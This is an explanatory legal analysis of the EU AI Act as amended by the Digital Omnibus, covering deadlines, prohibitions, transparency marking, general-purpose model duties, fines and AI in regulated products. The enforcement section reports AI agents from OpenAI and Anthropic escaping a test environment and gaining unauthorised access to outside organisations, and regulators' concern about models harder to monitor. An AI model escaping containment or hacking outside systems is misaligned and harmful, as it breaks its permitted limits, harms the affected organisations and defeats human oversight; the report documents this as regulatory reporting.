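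Caroli is right about tools for private employers, provided that nobody changes them significantly. Soares gives the deadline for public authorities as 31 December 2030, but that is the date for the large-scale IT systems. The predicted race to market may turn out to be small. A tool built on another firm's language model is hard to leave unchanged for years, since that firm may withdraw the old model. The exemption will probably last longest for simple scoring programs that nobody needs to update.

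It could also discourage repairs. If the software company discovers in 2029 that its tool ranks women too low, a thorough fix might count as a significant change and trigger the full cost of compliance. Leaving the tool alone would be cheaper under the AI Act, though not necessarily under discrimination law.

In 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed exempting systems already on the market. They recalled that objection in their opinion on the Omnibus, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

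The main argument for the exemption is that certifying old systems retroactively would be expensive. The high-risk requirements cover how a company builds a system as well as how the system performs. Article 10, for example, sets quality criteria for training data. A company that trained its model in 2024 and kept poor records might have to rebuild it, and customers who bought it lawfully could lose a tool they rely on.

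Exempt systems, whatever their age, must still comply with data protection law and the Act's prohibitions, including the new ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material. Article 2(11) also allows member states to give workers more protection when employers use AI. But the prohibitions cover only extreme cases. A hiring tool that is merely inaccurate doesn't violate them, and the high-risk rules are meant to address that problem.

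The cost argument is convincing for the supermarket, which bought its tool before the rules applied, but much weaker for the hotel chain, which bought in 2029 from a company that had had years to prepare. Parliament and the Council could have protected existing customers and still set a final date for new sales. They accepted a similar deadline for public authorities, whose tools must comply by August 2030 even if they are already in use.

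## What the Omnibus left in force

The Omnibus postponed very little besides the high-risk rules. As of December 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions, its rules for general-purpose AI models and the transparency duties in Article 50 apply. The duty to support employees' AI literacy also applies, though the Omnibus softened it.

### The eight older prohibitions

Article 5 has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. The European Commission gives each a short name in its overview of the Act, but most of the bans are narrower than their names suggest. They cover:

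- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, if this distorts their decisions and is likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that does similar harm
- social scoring, if a rating of people's behaviour or character leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or character traits alone
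- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a facial recognition database
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person

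The first seven apply to companies that sell such a system and to organisations that use one. The last covers only use.

The supermarket chain may not read its employees' moods, but this ban wouldn't apply to a mood-reading camera pointed only at customers, because a shop is not the customers' workplace. The chain would still have to tell customers about the system under Article 50, and from December 2027 the camera would be a high-risk system.

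Enforcement started later than the bans. The rules on penalties have applied since August 2025, but the chapter on market surveillance, which gives national authorities their powers to investigate, applied only from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. For a year and a half, companies were therefore subject to bans that few authorities were equipped to enforce. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission announced the start of enforcement against prohibited practices in a press release of 30 July 2026. The ninth ban, on intimate imagery and child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

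### Article 50, duty by duty

Article 50 contains four duties to disclose the use of AI, two for providers and two for deployers. All four started on 2 August 2026. The information must be clear, and people must get it no later than their first contact with the system or the content.

The first duty requires providers to design AI that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. For example, a job applicant chatting with "Anna from recruitment" needs to be told, but someone talking to a toy robot probably doesn't. The law also exempts certain systems for detecting or investigating crime.

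The second duty requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. People may not notice the mark. According to the European Commission's page on the code of practice for AI-generated content, the marking technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the type of content.

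Images are easier to mark than text. A provider can hide a pattern in an image's pixels that survives some editing, but copying a paragraph into another program loses any information stored in the original file. A provider can also make the model slightly favour certain words, which leaves a statistical trace, but this can't be detected reliably in a short text. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter what the user put in. A spelling checker therefore doesn't have to mark a cover letter it corrects, but a program that writes the letter from a few notes does.

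The third duty requires deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them. The supermarket's customers would get this notice.

The fourth duty, visible labelling, requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Deployers must also disclose that AI wrote or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editors check an AI-written report on an election can therefore publish it without a label, but a deepfake photograph of a candidate needs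 one even if the editors approved it.

The second and fourth duties can apply to the same picture. If an advertising agency uses an image generator to show a well-known footballer shopping at the supermarket, the company behind the generator must itself put the invisible mark in the file, and the agency must itself tell viewers that the scene is artificial.

### Four months for marking

The Omnibus changed the timetable for only one of these duties. Under the new Article 111(4), providers of content-generating systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. This transitional period is four months, as Recital 38 states, not the three months given in a Council summary.

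Newer systems got no extra time, as the law firm Lewis Silkin points out. An image generator launched in July could produce unmarked pictures until December, while one launched in mid-August had to mark them from launch. The other three duties had no grace period. An agency that made a deepfake with the older generator in September had to label it, even though the generator's provider did not yet have to mark the image.

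Marking now applies to both old and new systems, but Article 111(4) does not mention content that older systems produced before the deadline. Many unmarked images and texts will therefore stay in circulation, so the absence of a mark is poor evidence that a picture is real.

### The code of practice on marking and labelling

Article 50 sets out what companies must achieve but gives few technical details. Independent experts, with the AI Office as facilitator, wrote a voluntary code of practice that fills some of the gaps. It has two sections, one for providers on marking and detection and one for deployers on labelling deepfakes and text. Providers must generally use several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Layers help because a screenshot of a photograph loses the information stored alongside the image but may keep a watermark in the pixels.

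The Commission gave its opinion on the code on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, judged it adequate a day later, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. Other companies must show that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them case by case.

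By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed. The European Commission's list of 18 November has 266, of which 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta signed though it had refused to sign the 2025 code for general-purpose models. Amazon and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed at least part of the 2025 code but are not on the November list.

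The Commission slightly overstates the code's legal certainty by calling it a "legally certain pathway" to compliance. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and don't give a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts a signatory's marking can still challenge it. But few authorities are likely to pursue a company for following measures that the Commission and the AI Board have both approved.

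The Omnibus also ended the Commission's power to approve these codes through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect. The Commission instead assesses whether a code is adequate. If it finds a code inadequate, it may still use an implementing act to set common rules.

The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July, only thirteen days before the duties began. It had approved only their content. In the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026), it postponed formal adoption until translations into all EU languages were ready. A company that designed its marking in the spring had to work from drafts.

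### What makers of general-purpose models must do

Articles 53 to 55 have applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus left their wording alone. Under Article 53, every provider must

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request,
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and can't do,
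- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for works whose owners have opted out of text and data mining, and
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The second of these matters most to the software company, which needs to know the limits of the underlying language model to document its hiring tool properly in 2027. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

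Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The provider must test such a model, including by deliberately attacking it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

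These duties also have a voluntary code, which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews (2025). Meta declined, saying the code restricts innovation, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

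The Omnibus kept the later deadline for older models. Under Article 111(3), providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A hiring tool built on a language model from 2024 may therefore reach the market before the model's provider has to hand over any documentation. The extra time matters less for the most capable models, because developers replace them so often that few from before August 2025 will still be important in 2027.

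### The first months of enforcement

No one could punish a breach of these duties in their first year. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, which it exercises through the AI Office. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to fix a breach, reduce a systemic risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

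The AI Office used the mildest of these powers first. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the AI Office's approach was very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

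The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But Article 101, which sets out fines for model providers, covers any failure to comply with an information request, so a company that ignored the letter because of its title would risk a fine.

By October the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while Anthropic's technology gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Officials told Foo (2026) at the end of July that both companies had informed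 the Commission about the incidents before making them public. The companies later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in Dublin on 14 October, without naming any companies, that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's scientific panel that one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

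By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

It is doubtful whether the Commission could fine either company for the incidents themselves. Both happened during tests, and lawyers who spoke to Euronews disagree about whether the Act applies to them. An article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), builds the case against from three definitions in the Act:

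1. A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it is on the market.
2. A provider of a model is someone who puts it on the market under their own name.
3. Putting a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time.

Together these mean that a model that has never left its developer's laboratory isn't yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense and has no provider, so the duties in Articles 53 to 55 would apply to no one. This also casts doubt on Stan's statement that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

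The best argument for the opposing view, that the duties begin before release, is in Article 55. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the duties began only at release, the word "development" would add little. OpenAI or Anthropic could reply that the word refers to development after release, when a company trains new versions of a model that customers already use. Both readings are possible, and no court has decided between them.

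The answer may also differ between the two cases, because the exclusion covers a model only until it reaches the market. If the Claude models that broke into the three organisations were already on sale in the EU, Anthropic could not rely on the exclusion, even though the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's position is stronger if, as Huxiu says, its agent ran on a model still in internal testing that the company didn't intend to release.

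Either company could also object that the Commission had no power to fine anyone when the incidents took place, because both were public by 31 July and Article 101 did not apply until 2 August. The duties themselves already existed, at least for models launched after August 2025.

The requests for information have a stronger legal basis than a fine would. Both companies sell other advanced models in the EU, and the AI Office is entitled to ask how they secure and monitor those models. If the answers revealed poor security around a released model, the Commission could act on that without settling the legal status of the one that escaped. The legal gap would still matter for prevention, because a dangerous model can do damage before its developer sells it.

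The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to go further. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, calls on EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support it. The groups also want the EU to be able to check what providers tell it, since the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. This second demand is more useful for now, because a power to fine companies for wrong answers achieves little if the AI Office can't tell which answers are wrong.

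### The high-risk requirements are almost unchanged

The Omnibus delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) but changed the wording of only two of those eight articles.

| Article | What it requires | What the Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Meeting the other requirements, given the system's purpose and the state of the art | Nothing |
| 9 | Managing risks throughout the system's life | Nothing |
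| 10 | Suitable data for training and testing, with checks for bias | Moved the rule on sensitive personal data to a new Article 4a |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Let more companies use a simplified form |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Nothing |
| 13 | Clear instructions for deployers | Nothing |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | Nothing |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Nothing |

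The change to Article 10 mostly moves text to a new article. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, and the new article extends that permission to others. The change to Article 11 lets small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) describe their systems on the short form that the original Act reserved for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). SMCs are companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of an SME.

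The Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 42 that repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, under which a system that meets that law's security requirements also counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15. According to Recital 19, the addition is meant to make the existing rule more visible.

The work for the hiring tool is therefore almost the same as it would have been under the old August 2026 deadline. A company that prepared for that deadline has lost very little of its investment.

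The rules will change more for some products. The new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit individual requirements where existing product law, such as the law on lifts, already gives equivalent protection. Machinery has moved to a separate regime.

Article 27 still requires certain deployers of Annex III systems to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a system, examining its likely effects on people. The duty starts on 2 December 2027. To prepare for it, the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November. Comments on the template are open until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk.

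### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets three levels of fines. The maximum at each level is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million for a prohibited practice, €60 million for a breach of Article 50 and €20 million for misleading an authority. National authorities impose most of these fines, but the Omnibus gives the AI Office power to impose them for certain systems.

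For SMEs, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts instead. The Omnibus extends this rule to SMCs, but only for the two lower levels of fines. An SMC with a turnover of €100 million now risks at most €3 million for failing to label a deepfake, down from €15 million under the original Act. For a prohibited practice, it still risks up to €35 million, while an SME with a turnover of €20 million risks up to €1.4 million.

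Neither discount applies to general-purpose models, because their fines come from Article 101. In theory, a start-up with hardly any revenue could be fined €15 million over a model it had trained, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

The Omnibus also adds one offence to the middle tier of fines in Article 99. Once the high-risk rules apply, a supplier can be fined for withholding information that the provider of a high-risk system needs under Article 25. That would give the software company some leverage over the firm that supplies its language model.

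The table gives the general maximums, without the discounts for smaller companies.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine (the higher amount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older prohibitions (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child abuse material (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
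| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, softened on 27 July 2026 | No general EU maximum; member states set the penalties |
| Duties for general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) | Model providers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | €15 million or 3%, since 2 August 2026 |
| Correct answers to authorities' requests (Article 99(5)) | Anyone who replies to a request | 2 August 2025 | €7.5 million or 1% |
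| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Providers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Machine-readable marking (Article 50(2)) | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Labelling deepfakes and certain texts (Article 50(4)) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
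| High-risk rules for Annex III systems | Mainly providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk rules for Annex I systems | Mainly providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

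## AI built into regulated products

EU safety laws covered machines, medical devices and toys long before the AI Act, and each law has its own requirements and conformity assessment. The AI Act added a second set of requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by twelve such laws, listed in Section A of Annex I. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner that contains AI would therefore have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system under two laws.

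Industry describes applying both the AI Act and product law to the same product as double regulation. The original Act limited the extra work by letting manufacturers add AI checks to the risk and quality systems they already had, and it made the AI requirements part of the sector's conformity assessment. According to recital 37 of the Omnibus, the AI Act doesn't duplicate product law, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. According to recital 42, however, the AI Act and machinery law "might lead to overlaps". Even with a single assessment, a manufacturer must interpret two legal texts and follow two sets of standards.

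### The breakdown of 28 April

According to Conventus Law, Parliament and the Council had agreed by late April 2026 on the new dates for the high-risk rules, but not on AI in regulated products. They met on 28 April for the last scheduled political session, which ended without agreement after twelve hours (The Next Web, 2026). Bracy (2026), in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, reports that Parliament wanted to move sector laws from Section A to Section B, but the Council resisted.

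The move would have left each sector's own law to impose the AI requirements. The Next Web lists the disputed products as medical devices, toys, connected cars and industrial machinery. The main vehicle safety laws were already in Section B, so the dispute could affect cars only through other laws, such as the radio equipment law.

The push came mainly from the centre-right European People's Party and from Germany. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted lighter rules for industrial AI, arguing that sector laws already cover many of the products. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the Council needed to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. The trade association DigitalEurope, which represents companies that would benefit, put the unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion. That is over seventy times the Commission's highest estimate of the savings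 from its whole proposal, although the proposal didn't include the sector moves.

Parliament was divided. Brando Benifei, an Italian member, warned that moving every sector would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, blamed an alliance between the European People's Party and the far right. Kokalari cited Parliament's strong mandate, but the March vote was on the whole text, so it is weak evidence of support for moving the sectors.

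Eight days later the negotiators agreed on a compromise. Machinery moved to Section B. The other eleven laws, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts, stayed in Section A, and the Commission gained the power to reduce AI Act duties for them. The Omnibus justifies treating machinery differently by citing the "specific nature" of machines and their sector, but doesn't explain why medical devices are different. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) attribute the exception to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They write for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposed the move.

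### What counts as a safety component

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which matters for products in both sections. AI that is only one part of a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside check. Under the new Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it meets either of two tests:

- It fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
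- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Both tests were in the original Act. The Omnibus added the explanation of "safety function" because, according to recital 7, the old definition was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the purpose test on what a provider writes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so the provider largely controls the result. They base the failure test on how the system is built and what happens when it goes wrong.

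The draft guidelines compare two AI systems used in home heating. The first adjusts a gas appliance to burn fuel more efficiently. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or explosion or produce carbon monoxide. The second learns a household's habits and schedules the heating. It is not a safety component, because a failure would leave the house cold or raise the bill. The draft still quotes the old definition of a safety component. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026).

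The Omnibus added three paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides 1a and brings back any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

Paragraph 1a therefore changes little. Systems with neither a safety purpose nor dangerous failures were never safety components, and 1b overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure would be dangerous. The main effect of 1a is to give manufacturers a clear sentence to cite.

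It may have one real effect, though. The definition covers danger to property, while 1b mentions only "health and safety". Suppose a packaging machine has an AI system that varies the motor's speed to save electricity, and nothing else. There are three possibilities:

- If a fault can only waste electricity, the system is not a safety component.
- If a fault could start the machine while a worker is clearing a jam, 1b makes it one.
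- If a fault could only burn out the motor, the system meets the failure test in the definition, but 1a excludes it and 1b does not clearly bring it back.

A court could treat "health and safety" in 1b as shorthand for the longer phrase in the definition. The plain wording favours the manufacturer.

The manufacturer can also change the answer through the product's design. If a separate, conventional controller keeps the motor within safe limits and prevents unexpected starts whatever the AI does, a fault in the AI no longer endangers anyone. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, but they set no threshold for how likely the danger must be.

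Providers classify their own products, as they do with Annex III systems, but they have to document and register an exemption only for Annex III systems. A manufacturer that decides its energy optimiser is harmless doesn't have to report that decision to anyone under the AI Act, so an authority may learn of a wrong classification only after an accident.

Under paragraph 1c, an outside check no longer counts towards high-risk status if the law requires it solely because of other risks, such as radio interference. This can exclude AI that has a safety function. For example, a wireless camera that warns parents when a child approaches a swimming pool isn't high-risk if radio interference is the only reason it needs an outside check.

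### Products that stay under both laws

For the eleven laws still in Section A, the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, which include risk management, data quality, quality management and the duties of importers. The Commission can limit a duty only if the sector's law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if the limit does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The AI Act's link with the Cyber Resilience Act already works in a similar way for cybersecurity.

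The Commission must specify the products and duties by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts (binding measures that supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law). Parliament or the Council can veto such an act within three months or extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopts an act on the last day, manufacturers may not know until February 2028 whether it will take effect. Their high-risk rules start six months later.

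How much the Commission can remove is uncertain. If recital 37 is correct that the AI Act only adds what product law lacks, the Commission has nothing to remove. The most likely candidates for removal are general duties that most product laws also impose in some form, such as keeping documentation.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in CT scans. The narrower definition of a safety component doesn't help the company, because the software is itself a medical device. Such software normally needs a notified body's approval under medical device law, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. From 2 August 2028 the AI requirements will be part of that approval, and the company can cover both laws with one quality management system.

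The Commission might decide that the medical rules on quality management are sufficient and limit Article 17 of the AI Act. Limiting Article 10, on training data, would be harder to justify, because a device can do well on average in a clinical study and still miss tumours in a group of patients who were rare in its training data. The Commission cannot limit the hospital's duties as a deployer, which are in Article 26.

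The definition matters more for AI that is only part of a scanner. A program that removes noise from the images is meant to improve their quality, but if it could also erase a small tumour, its failure would endanger patients and it would be a safety component under paragraph 1b.

### Who checks the AI

Some sector laws let a manufacturer assess its own product by applying harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) clarifies that including high-risk AI in the product does not by itself remove this option, as long as standards or common specifications also cover the AI.

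AI in a toy is high-risk only if the toy needs an outside check. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says this classification does not depend on which assessment procedure the manufacturer chooses, so a toymaker that applies the standards and assesses its own product cannot use that choice to argue that the AI is not high-risk. Otherwise a company could avoid the AI requirements by picking the cheaper assessment.

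A few systems are high-risk by both routes. For example, software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first is on the Annex III list and can also be a medical device. If it is, the provider must follow the assessment procedure in medical device law.

Notified bodies that already check Section A products may assess the AI in them for now, if the authorities have verified their independence and competence as part of their existing designation. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can use a single application for both laws where the sector's law provides for it. One AI Act designation covers all the Section A laws they already work under.

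A body must also specify which kinds of AI it can assess, using a list of codes in the new Annex XIV. For example, image-processing systems and generative AI have separate codes. This should prevent a body with expertise in X-ray tubes from certifying a language model only because both are used in medical devices.

It is unclear when this temporary power ends, because the 18-month limit appears in recital 18 but not in Article 43(3). If the recital's limit applies, a body that applies in January 2028 could be unable to certify AI until an authority approves its application. A company that wants the body to check its tumour software that spring could then have to wait, just before the requirements start.

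### Machinery under its own law

The main EU law for machines is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission must add AI requirements to the health and safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III. This annex is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses of AI.

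These additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) therefore concludes that the Omnibus creates no immediate new obligations for all machinery.

The move will benefit manufacturers by putting all their requirements in one law. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects it to spare them a separate assessment of the AI under the AI Act, but the Act already made its requirements part of the machine's own assessment.

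The Commission has less freedom with machinery than with civil aviation, which was already in Section B. For aviation, the Omnibus only corrects the list of rules in which the Commission must take the AI requirements into account.

| Product | Where the AI requirements are | What the Commission must do | If the Commission does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other Section A products | AI Act | Decide which duties to limit by 2 August 2027 | The full requirements start on 2 August 2028 |
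| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, once amended | Add requirements that give protection consistent with the AI Act, applying by 2 August 2028 | No equivalent set of AI requirements |
| Civil aviation | Aviation rules | Take the AI requirements into account when it makes those rules | No equivalent set of AI requirements |

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot arm that works beside people in a factory. A camera and an AI model monitor the space around the arm and stop it when someone comes too close. The draft guidelines give almost the same example and classify the system as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury.

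Whether it is high-risk is less certain. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside check for machines with built-in safety systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to the machine safety company IBF Solutions, industry representatives say the meaning of this phrase is unsettled. A model that keeps learning on the factory floor fits the description, but one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze may not.

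If a frozen model doesn't count, and nothing else requires the arm to have an outside check, the arm's collision-avoidance system isn't high-risk. The new AI requirements would then not apply to it, although it does the same job and can fail to detect a worker in the same way. This gap comes from the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's original test for high-risk status, so leaving machinery in Section A would not have closed it.

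If the system is high-risk, the requirements depend on the date of sale. An arm sold in March 2027 needs the outside check and must have a reliable control system, but there may not yet be specific rules on the AI's training data. An arm sold in September 2028 must meet the new requirements, if the Commission is on time. Until there are AI standards for machinery, the manufacturer can follow the AI Act's standards and be presumed to conform with the machinery requirements. Where there are no harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to limit their liability by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology.

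Moving the requirements for robots into machinery law could make the rules stricter in one respect. The exemption for models already on the market covers only duties under the AI Act. Unless the Commission adds a similar exemption, every robot arm sold after the new requirements start will have to meet them, even if the model is years old.

### One rulebook per sector, or one for AI

Ståhl and Romani illustrate the case against the move with a forklift whose AI is meant to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise them as a person, and the driver has to brake. Nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault, because there is no record. The AI Act's rules on data and logs address this kind of failure, and Ståhl and Romani argue that machinery workers now face uncertainty until 2028.

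If machinery had stayed in Section A, its AI requirements would still have started on 2 August 2028, like those for lifts, so the move did not cause the gap. In the meantime, machinery law requires the outside check for self-evolving safety systems from January 2027.

The AI Act's requirements for lifts start automatically, but those for machines don't exist until the Commission writes them. If the Commission is late, as it was with its guidelines on high-risk classification, machines will be left without these requirements. Ståhl and Romani are right that the AI Act's standards cannot fill this gap, because a standard shows a manufacturer how to meet a legal requirement, and without the requirement nobody has to follow it.

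Some protection may disappear even if the Commission acts on time. The provisions it must carry over do not include the AI Act's fines, so penalties will depend on each member state's machinery law. They also leave out Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers about high-risk AI at the workplace. An employer would still have to tell workers about a forklift feature that scores drivers' performance, because it would remain an Annex III system under the AI Act, but would not have the same duty for the AI that decides when the forklift brakes.

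The case for a single rulebook is strongest for a company that makes only machines. Its engineers already assess what happens when a sensor or brake fails, and they can assess the AI in the same work. The authority that inspects the machine can judge whether a misread camera image would hurt someone. A general AI rule has to use broad terms such as "appropriate" accuracy, whereas a machinery rule could specify how reliably a robot must detect a person.

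Several industry associations weakened the argument that sector law makes the AI Act unnecessary when they also sought to delay the part of sector law that deals with AI. They asked the Commission's expert group on machinery to postpone the outside checks for AI under the Machinery Regulation until at least 24 months after official guidance on them was final. The ETUC opposed the request.

Suppliers also lose from separate rulebooks. A company that sells the same person-detection camera to makers of robots and lifts will have to document it under both machinery law and the AI Act. Because only machinery was moved, the company has two regimes to follow instead of the twelve Benifei feared, and the extra compliance cost should be small if the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements closely. But close copying would also reduce what machine makers gain from having their own law.

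The compromise is defensible for machinery if manufacturers and workers see the new requirements early. The Omnibus doesn't guarantee that, because it sets a deadline for the requirements to apply but not for the Commission to publish them. Parliament and the Council normally have two months to object, so the Commission could send them its text as late as the end of May 2028 and still meet the deadline. Ståhl and Romani want a public timetable with milestones well before then, which would help the robot manufacturer as much as the people who work beside its robots.

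## The ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child abuse material

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no new prohibitions. A few weeks later, xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature on the social network X, and the ninth ban in Article 5 is a response to how people used it. Mathrubhumi reported that users could alter photos of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Some of the people in the photos were children.

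The best available figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. From this it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate for children is based on about a hundred images, or 0.5% of the sample, so the true number could be a few thousand higher or lower.

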